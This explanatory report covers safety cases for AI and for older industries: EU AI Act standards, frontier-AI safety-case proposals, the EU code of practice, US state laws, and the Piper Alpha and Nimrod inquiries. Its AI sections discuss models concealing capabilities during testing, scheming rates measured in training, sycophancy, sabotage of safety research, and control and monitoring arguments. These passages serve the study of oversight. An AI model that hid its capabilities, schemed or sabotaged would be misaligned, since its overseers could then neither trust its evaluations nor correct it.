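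One standard, EN 18286, has since arrived. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including how the provider documents its work and controls the product over its lifetime. The standard addresses only one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The maker of a CV-sorting tool can now use it to show that the company is well organised, but it doesn't specify how often the tool may reject a qualified applicant. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still in development.

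In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later start date does not change this. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. By December 2026, those standards were 20 months past their first deadline, with 12 months left before the first group of rules applies.

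### Assurance cases in the meantime

A provider must comply with the Act even when there is no standard to follow. It still has to document the system and show that it meets each requirement, but must work out for itself what counts as enough. For some biometric systems, a provider without a harmonised standard to follow must also pay an outside body for an assessment it could otherwise have done itself.

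In their article for KAN, Adler and Klaes recommend assurance cases wherever people have too little experience with a technology. They also want regulators and standards bodies to agree on what an "AI system" is, since nobody can look for gaps in the standards until it is clear which products they are meant to cover. Finally, they suggest building parts of the case into the product, so that the software checks the case's assumptions during use. For example, a CV-sorting tool tested only on applications in German could alert its owner when many arrive in Polish.

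Adler and Klaes reported in 2022 that researchers in a follow-up project, LOPAAS, were taking such ideas to the committees writing three documents: a German rule for autonomous systems, the technical report TR 5469 and a document on AI in road vehicles. All three concern machines that can injure people, and an assurance case for hiring software would have to address a different kind of harm.

Suppose the maker of a CV-sorting tool tests it on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and the tool wrongly rejects 50 of the men and 80 of the women. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the company can be fairly sure it is real. It can look for the cause, retrain the model and test again. If a gap of one percentage point remains, the company can record it in an assurance case and compare it with the gap among human recruiters. But there is still no agreed limit on the gap,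 the same difficulty that the makers of the warehouse robot had. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no authority has had to rule on such a case under them.

### The first proposals for frontier AI

Developers of general-purpose models face a wider gap, because people can use the same model to write a poem, run a company's software or plan a cyberattack. In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed borrowing the safety case from older industries. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes, which they defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

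- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or somebody using it, tried.
- Control: the model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could get past the safeguards, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- Deference: the model is too capable for people to judge, but AI advisers that people have good reason to trust consider it safe.

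A developer with a weak model can rely on the inability argument, which needs little more than tests that the model fails. As models improve, that argument stops being true, and the developer has to move down the list to arguments whose evidence is harder to get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also mentions that an AI system might conceal a dangerous capability during testing. Older industries don't have this problem, because equipment such as a pressure valve doesn't perform differently when an inspector is present.

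Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range of hazards, including help with building weapons, and argued that both companies and governments could use safety cases. To support the idea, Clymer and colleagues cited the use of safety cases in the six British industries that Sujan and colleagues reviewed, and Buhl and colleagues cited their use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. These examples are weaker support than they seem, since Sujan and colleagues found that companies mostly adopted safety cases because regulators required them. In addition, airliner manufacturers do not use them.

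The idea still spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers published templates based on the arguments of Clymer and colleagues. In 2025 Hilton and colleagues, from the same institute, argued that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They also listed open problems, including what a case's top-level claim should be and which notation to use.

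In the same year, safety engineers at the University of York published their own approach, the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It starts from the whole system in its setting, of which the AI model is one part. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to answer nurses' questions about doses, the developer can show that the model refuses to help with weapons, but somebody also has to show that a nurse would notice a wrong dose. The BIG argument combines York's existing methods, including SACE and AMLAS, with an argument about general-purpose models, and treats safety alongside ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness.

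### A case written after the system is built

The most detailed criticism of the frontier AI proposals also comes from York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) welcome the interest in safety cases but think AI researchers use the name while leaving out much of the method. Habli also helped develop the BIG argument, so the critics have an alternative to promote.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In the AI proposals, a developer finishes a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad enough. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start the safety case during design and continue it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds at an engine before approving it, but the engine is safe because of decisions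 they made throughout its development, and the bird test is only one of many checks on those decisions.

They illustrate the difference with a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The hazard begins with the training data, which contain too much text for developers to remove all the relevant scientific knowledge. The developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests but doesn't work every time. They might next train it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Finally, somebody with authority has to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because people rate flattery highly.

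A safety case written only for release might contain just the final test of how often the model refuses, while one written during development would also record why the developers kept certain data and what else they could have done. This record matters to a reviewer because some decisions are very expensive to reverse. If filtering the training data is the best safeguard, the developers need to know before they spend months training the model.

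The remaining risk can be large. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which extra training reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend. If the lower rate were 0.5% and carried over to real use, a model that performed a million similar tasks would scheme in 5,000 of them. The tests were designed to provoke scheming, so the real rate could be much lower, but the developer would have to argue that it is.

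The critics also object to splitting the case into separate parts for stages such as early training, since decisions at one stage affect the others. They fault one of the AI Security Institute's templates for moving directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template includes no argument for why poor results on a set of hacking tests mean that the model could not help a real attacker, who may have better tools and more time.

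Much of this criticism is fair, but it compares the AI proposals with the ideal in older industries more than with actual practice. Few of the companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed developed a safety case continuously alongside the product. Clymer and colleagues also chose to write about deployment decisions, and said developers could adapt their method to training decisions.

The critics have not tested their own version either. They draw a GSN tree whose top goal is that the AI system does not lead to "catastrophic impact". Below it are two hazardous events: the model helps with weapons, or it only pretends to share its developers' goals. Each event has controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the tree shows how such a case might look, but not that a company could complete one for a real model.

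Their treatment of ALARP has a gap too. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the risk look infinite, and suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem because a developer may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's method for the chemical plant shows how little this helps. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, each death counts as £2 million, and the developer must spend up to ten times the benefit. Removing the risk would then justify spending

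8 billion × 1/1,000,000 × £2 million × 10 = £160 billion.

If the chance is one in a billion, the figure is £160 million. A large developer could afford that, but the first sum would stop almost any project. Nobody knows how to tell which probability is closer to the truth for a particular model.

### Should the arguments become standards?

Clymer and colleagues suggested that parts of a safety case could eventually become hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reject this because companies use safety cases under goal-based regulation so that each can argue from its own circumstances. A fixed rule would take that freedom away and could quickly go out of date. For example, a standard might allow release if a model solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking problems, but a year later users might connect the same model to tools that let it solve half.

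Standards still have advantages. Two reviewers applying a fixed test should reach the same verdict, a company can plan for the test, and outsiders can see when a company weakens its own requirements. Britain's drone regulator replaced free-form safety cases with a standard assessment partly to make its decisions more consistent, and AI regulators are likely to face the same pressure if they ever have to review many cases.

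The companies' own policies show how vague risk limits can be without standards. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged their risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could allow all of them to become riskier together.

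Feakins and colleagues would also like industry standards for particular hazards, similar to the safety integrity levels that carmakers use, which narrows the disagreement. Such standards could, for example, specify how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, while the developer would still have to argue that the tests and safeguards together made the model safe enough.

China has gone further towards fixed rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national standard from April 2025 that covers 31 categories of risk from generative AI and sets numerical thresholds for tests before release. The categories mostly concern matters such as illegal content, discrimination and consumer rights, where a tester can read an answer and decide whether it breaks the rule. It is much harder to set a numerical threshold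 for an AI system escaping its developers' control, because there is no record of past cases to calibrate it against. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and maintain frameworks much like those of Western companies.

### Evidence or advocacy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objects to safety cases more fundamentally. He thinks that writing one makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for safety will look for facts that help its argument and may stop when the argument sounds good enough. If the team had to estimate the risk instead, it could report whatever it found, including that the model is probably dangerous.

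Safety engineers know about this problem, and one of their remedies is to look for defeaters. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases written just to confirm a decision. In their view, he is repeating an old debate within safety engineering, intentionally or not.

That reply answers only half of the objection. Starting earlier gives a team more chances to change the design, but the same people must still conclude that the model is safe if the company wants to release it. British defence offers a better answer, since the ministry accepts safety case reports that conclude a system is not safe enough. A company racing its competitors has less reason to report that conclusion. An outside reviewer, or a second team assigned to argue that the model is unsafe, could help.

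Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. The critics dismiss this proposal because the defence authorities had considered and rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading both would work badly for AI.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models and instead points developers to a code of practice written by independent experts. The code's safety chapter covers risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

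Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Until one exists, a justification written by the developer takes the place of a standard.

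Signatories write two main documents. The Framework explains how the company manages risk in general, and the Model Report applies this to a particular model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the second to a model card, the summary that developers often publish with a new model. The text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests a closer comparison with a safety case:

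| Part of a safety case | What signatories must provide |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Argument | A "detailed justification" of that claim, including the safety margins |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators |
| Acceptance criterion | Measurable risk tiers, which the company defines and justifies in its Framework |
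| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
| Updates | A new report if something undermines the justification, and normally every six months for the company's most capable models |

Under the code, a company may release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can answer 50% of the questions in a test of practical laboratory skills. Its new model answers 42%, but after each of the company's last three releases, users found better ways to question the model and raised its score by up to 12 points. A sensible margin would therefore be at least 12 points. That takes the new model to 54%, so the company should add the safeguards before release. The code requires the margin to allow for this kind of error, but doesn't give the size of the margin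 or the 50% threshold.

The code partly addresses the York critics' complaint about timing. Signatories have to run lighter tests during development, at points they define in advance, for example by time or computing power. The manager who monitors risk should not also be in charge of research or products. A company can also argue that a new model is as safe as an earlier one that meets certain conditions, which resembles FDA's comparison of new pumps with older ones.

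The code does not require approval before release. A company must send its Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it may send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. An offshore operator in Britain, by contrast, normally submits its safety case six months before a production platform starts up and must wait for acceptance.

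### American state laws

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires less argument. It covers "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

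Developers publish a transparency report with each new model. The report has to summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers don't have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no official has to agree before the model goes on sale. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

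Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risk. Still, breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the law prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But violations are harder to prove when a company's framework is vague. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so better standards could make frameworks more precise without a new law.

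New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's law, it centres on a published framework and incident reports. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. New York could therefore ask for more detail later.

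An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits don't replace safety cases, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework, as it promised, without explaining why those tests are enough.

### What companies promise and publish

The frameworks these laws refer to began as voluntary policies. In the SaferAI assessment, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified.

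These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on which criteria SaferAI chose and how it judged companies against them. Still, given the low scores for risk tolerance, most of these companies probably could not have written a convincing safety case at the time, because they had not said what "safe enough" meant.

Few AI companies promised to write a safety case. Feakins and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that included safety cases in their frameworks. Google DeepMind's commitment is more explicit. In September 2025 the company described reviewing a safety case before it releases any model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels", and it extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026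 and now relies on periodic risk reports. It estimates the danger in these reports instead of undertaking to show that a model is safe, which is closer to what Greenblatt wanted.

An earlier Anthropic document shows how similar the two can be. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, mainly Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here meant that a model might act against its developers' intentions, for instance by tampering with safety research. Anthropic argued that the model showed no sign of consistent hidden goals, that it would struggle to plan anything complicated without revealing this in its written reasoning, and that monitoring and other safeguards made successful sabotage less likely. It then went through the main ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

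The report has a claim, an argument and evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version with fewer redactions and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. But Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the report could not have informed the decision to release it.

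## What accident inquiries found about safety cases

Two British inquiries did much to shape engineers' expectations and fears about safety cases. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, investigated the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The platform had no safety case, and he recommended that every offshore installation should have one. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The Nimrod did have a safety case, but the people who prepared it had listed the fatal hazard without properly assessing it.

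### Piper Alpha: a platform without a safety case

On 6 July 1988, a series of explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History*, which summarises Cullen's report. Most of the wreckage sank, so the inquiry relied heavily on survivors and other witnesses.

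Cullen concluded that the disaster most probably began with a maintenance job. Workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, and had covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. Nobody had told the night shift that the valve was missing. When the other pump stopped that evening, they tried to start the first one, and condensate escaped and exploded.

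Several other arrangements made the consequences of the explosion much worse. The walls around the area could resist fire but not a blast. The crew had set the firefighting water pumps to manual start so that divers would not be sucked into the intakes, and nobody managed to start them after the explosion. Loss Prevention Bulletin gives this as an example of putting personal safety ahead of process safety, the prevention of major fires and leaks. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, and some of it fed the fire. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst a large gas pipeline. Smoke filled the accommodation block, where many of the crew were waiting for helicopters that could not land.

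Some of these arrangements made sense on their own. An inspector who checked the walls against one rule and the diving procedure against another could have found little wrong with either. The danger came from the combination, and the regulations did not require the operator, Occidental, to work out what would happen if gas exploded while the water pumps were in manual mode.

Department of Energy inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster, and checked a sample of items each time. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticised these inspections. The government took responsibility for offshore safety away from the department. Cullen also thought that many of the regulations were outdated and too prescriptive, and could lead companies to put compliance ahead of safety.

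Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases*, writes that people at the operator BP had known for years that approved standards, certification and inspection could not by themselves identify every sequence of events leading to a major accident. He made this claim after Cullen's report, when it was easier to make.

### What Cullen recommended

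Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them at once. The first was that each installation should have a safety case. His proposed contents were much like what the offshore rules require today. The operator would also have to provide a temporary refuge where people could shelter from fire, smoke and gas. According to HSE, the first offshore safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

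Cullen thought a company should carry out this assessment primarily "to assure itself that its operations are safe", and only secondarily to demonstrate this to the regulator. He still thought the workforce and the public could reasonably expect such a demonstration. The order matters because a company writing for an inspector can stop when the inspector is satisfied. The inspector usually knows less about the platform than its crew does, and may never learn, for example, that the water pumps are set to manual.

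Wendes found the order "difficult to keep" even before the regulations existed. BP had to prepare cases for 28 installations, including two under construction, while trying to guess what the regulator would eventually want. It studied evacuation and rescue for 25 installations in about eight months. Draft guidance then pushed the company towards large calculations of risk. Wendes worried that the cases would turn into masses of probabilities, which look authoritative even when they rest on many assumptions. He also thought the work had made more people in the company aware of major hazards, and that its results were helping managers decide what to improve.

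Cullen returned to the subject after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people. British train operators already had safety cases. Cullen had recommended safety cases about a decade earlier as an alternative to box-ticking, but his second inquiry heard that companies had turned them into another form of it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the faults the inquiry heard about: unnecessary detail, reliance on outside consultants, writing driven by the regulations, and audits that checked only the process. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

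### How the Nimrod safety case was written

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime patrol aircraft. XV230, the one that burned, had joined the Royal Air Force in 1969. From September 2002, military regulations required aircraft like it to have a safety case, and work on the Nimrod's had begun in April 2001. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The case was finished in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

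Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These two groups overlap, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from a hot-air duct, was in both.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job. The review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave later said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 as "Tolerable".

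The Nimrod safety case formally involved the three parties that regulators usually want: a knowledgeable author, an owner who accepted the risk and an independent reviewer. But each could assume that another had done the checking. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland took no part, and very few knew that the safety case existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

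### From the missed hazard to the fire

The hazard developed in three stages. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct carrying hot air from the engines through a bay next to one of the fuel tanks. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit supplied by the duct, so the duct was hot during much of a normal flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. If one tank overfilled, a valve released fuel outside the aircraft, just ahead of the bay. The fuel could run back along the fuselage and get in through joints and seals.

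On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker and turned towards its operating area. According to the timeline in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute. The crew declared an emergency and began to descend towards Kandahar, but the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above saw the Nimrod explode. The fire had started where the crew could not reach it, in an area with no automatic extinguisher. All 14 people on board died.

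Haddon-Cave was certain that the duct ignited the fuel but less certain where the fuel came from, because most of the wreckage had disappeared. He thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking fuel coupling. If the fuel did overflow, the fire could have started without any component failing, because the valve and the duct would both have worked as designed. Engineers could therefore have missed the danger if they considered only how each part might break and not which parts were next to each other.

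The safety case contained several factual errors about this part of the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority describes them in its manual. The last column here is an inference about who could have noticed them.

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The area had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the area |
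| The duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use during flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition | Maintenance engineers |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone who checked the leak records |

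The last error was very large. If the fleet flew, say, 10,000 hours a year, a rate of one leak per million hours would mean one leak every 100 years.

A reader who believed the first statement would also have had less reason to investigate the others, because they would have expected any fire to be put out. In this respect, the safety case may have been worse than having none, but the hazard existed years before the safety case was written.

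### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise was spoiled because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. They therefore treated the safety case as documentation of what they already knew. Someone who thinks this way will see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible danger.

A long record without a certain kind of accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. The calculation used for driverless cars shows what its owner can conclude with 95% confidence:

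3.0 ÷ 300,000 hours = no more than one fire in 100,000 hours.

That still allows a rate ten times higher than one in a million hours. The Nimrod's 30-year record was also less relevant than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been there for only about half that time, the aircraft were ageing, and operations in Iraq and Afghanistan had increased the demands on them. There had also been warnings, such as the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared.

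Cost cuts and reorganisation made things worse. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% while its structure kept changing. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and reduced its airworthiness audits. An earlier review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work, but critics dismissed the warning as emotive crew-room comment. The leader of the Nimrod project team said he sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors.

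These pressures make it harder to judge safety cases, because a distracted project team might have handled another kind of safety analysis just as badly. According to the review, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks, and the ministry would then have dealt with them and avoided the loss. The first claim is convincing, because H73 was already on the list and a visit to the aircraft would have exposed several of the errors. The second is true only if commanders would have changed the aircraft, or restricted its use, when they badly needed it.

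### What the review proposed

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, but to stop outsourcing them and to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise case, supported by a single risk register and kept up to date throughout its life. Operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing it. A new definition would describe the case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

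He also shared the views of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should show where controls are inadequate. They advised against reconstructing the safety case that an old aircraft's designers should have written decades earlier. A team following this advice on the Nimrod would have spent less time on documents from the 1960s and more on the condition of the ducts in 2004.

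The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 as the new regulator of military flying. But the ministry kept the name "safety case" and most of the old definition, and contractors still write many of the cases. A more thorough case can also cost much more. Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

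### Later reports from offshore and rail engineers

Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, argue that offshore safety cases have moved away from what Cullen intended. Some run to between 800 and 1,000 pages, which few people on a platform will read. Between 1992 and 2015 the safety case rules grew from 17 regulations to 41. The regulator's website listed 19 review templates and guides for specialist topics, and because a case had to be self-contained, operators included enough detail for each specialist. They also had to show compliance with other laws, including one that covers washbasins and lavatories, which matter to the people on board but have little to do with preventing another Piper Alpha.

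Thompson and Taylor work for ERM, a consultancy, so they see many safety cases and also have a commercial interest in them. They want to keep the safety case system but have each case focus on major accidents and link to supporting documents held elsewhere. They give no data on how many cases are too long or whether shorter ones work better.

According to Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, railway signalling teams can put off checking tests, drawings and software versions until the safety case is due, then rush to finish before trains start running. By then, a serious problem is expensive to fix. Approval then discourages further changes, because a significant modification means updating the case and having it assessed again.

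One example is a small error in calculating how close a train was to a signalled route. Signallers were told to cancel a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching it or that any approaching train had stopped. This restriction stayed in place for a long time because the project team chose not to update the approved design. As a result, a process meant to control risk left people relying on a signaller's memory and attention instead of corrected equipment.

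Weits and Stanghellini admit that they simplified and exaggerated their examples, and call their paper partly "a work of fiction". The paper is therefore evidence of a mechanism that experienced engineers recognise, but not of how often it occurs. It also suggests that outsourcing is not the whole problem, since they say that people closely involved in railway signalling projects write the safety cases themselves.

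### Bad practice or a bad method?

Defenders of safety cases can reply that all these examples show people using a good method badly. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Nimrod example partly supports this reply, because the people involved broke existing rules. The project team did not follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ approved the work contrary to the relevant standards.

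The reply is less convincing when the same faults keep appearing. Cullen heard about them on the railways, Haddon-Cave found them in defence, and Fingleton's 2025 review described similar ones in the nuclear industry. The method is partly to blame. Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI applies here too, because a writer who has to argue for safety has little reason to look for doubts. Needing the regulator's acceptance gives the writer a further reason to present a tidy argument. A good organisation can resist these incentives, but relying on organisations to be unusually good is a weakness of the method.

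Inquiries cannot settle how serious that weakness is, because they study failures. If someone writing a safety case notices a hot duct and this prevents an accident, there is no inquiry. Finding a bad safety case after an accident also does not show that the case made the accident more likely. If half of all aircraft had poor safety cases, and the quality of the case made no difference to safety, investigators would still find a poor case after about half of all accidents. Haddon-Cave thought that a significant proportion of the ministry's cases had faults like the Nimrod's, and if he was right, most of the aircraft with faulty cases did not crash.

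The same limitation applies to Piper Alpha as evidence for the other side. Many other platforms had no safety case in 1988 and did not explode. A safety case might have led Occidental to build a better refuge, but it might not have prevented a careless handover between shifts. The government also made other changes afterwards, including a separate regulation on emergency valves for pipelines, so specific rules as well as safety cases may have contributed to any later improvement in safety.

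### Testing the remedies against the Nimrod

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but its approval was worthless because nobody there had read the reports. For independent challenge to work, a reviewer needs enough time, access to the aircraft and the authority to refuse approval, and somebody should check that the review took place. The Military Aviation Authority adds that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often overlook the critic's skills.

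Looking for defeaters would give the reviewer a more specific task. For H73, a reviewer could have asked when the duct was hot, which aircrew could have answered. The reviewer could also have asked how fuel might reach the duct, and earlier flights had already shown that fuel released during refuelling could re-enter the fuselage further back. The practice has helped some engineers who have tried it, but it would have achieved little at a handover meeting where everyone expected to sign.

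Shorter cases are easier to read. Weits and Stanghellini quote an article by the railway engineer Wim Coenraad, which suggests that a well-run project should need no more than ten pages and two weeks for its safety case. They would treat the case as a snapshot of safety records that the team keeps up to date anyway. Brevity alone would not have saved XV230, since a ten-page case could also have claimed a fire suppression system that did not exist. But a single page listing the open hazards would have made it much harder for BAE Systems to conceal how many there were, or for the project team and QinetiQ to overlook them.

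If operators had owned the safety case, it would have involved the people who knew how the crews used the duct. They might still not have questioned the case, because crews who see fuel leaks for years can come to regard them as normal. Haddon-Cave's own proposal differs slightly from Cullen's, since he wanted the regulator to own the risk case and help to write it. This would keep the work away from contractors, but a regulator that has helped to write a case is poorly placed to challenge it. BP divided the work more practically after Piper Alpha. A central team of specialists started it because expertise was scarce, then handed responsibility to the people running each platform and stayed on to advise them.

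## Studies of whether safety cases reduce accidents

Researchers do not know whether requiring safety cases reduces accidents. Most studies record what companies and regulators think of the rules, and the few that use accident figures cover periods when a lot else changed.

Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases without evidence that they worked. It seemed sensible for engineers to write down their reasoning about safety instead of leaving it implicit. Apart from case studies, mostly by academics, and anecdotes from companies, the reviewers found no evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. They pointed to airliners, which have extremely low accident rates and no safety cases. This shows that an industry can be very safe without safety cases, but not that others could do the same, because few have an authority that writes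 requirements as detailed as those for airliners.

### Chemical sites under the 1999 rules

Britain had a good opportunity to test whether safety cases reduce accidents in April 1999, when the first COMAH regulations took effect. About 120 sites entered the upper tier and had to write a full safety report for the first time. *COMAH Safety Report Regime* (Thomas, 2003) describes HSE's plan to compare these sites with those already in the top tier under the previous rules and with lower-tier sites, which did not have to write a report.

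The comparison with lower-tier sites, which have no safety reports, matters because accident rates may be falling everywhere. If dangerous incidents per 100 sites fell from 20 to 12 a year at the new entrants and from 20 to 15 at lower-tier sites, the reports could account for at most 3 of the 8 fewer incidents at the new entrants, since the lower-tier sites had 5 fewer without them.

Major accidents were too rare to compare, so HSE chose to count possible warning signs, such as fires, escapes of dangerous substances, failures of pressure equipment and chemical burns to the eye. It also planned to question about 45 of its inspectors, and it hired a consultancy, Entec, to survey operators so that the operators could speak freely.

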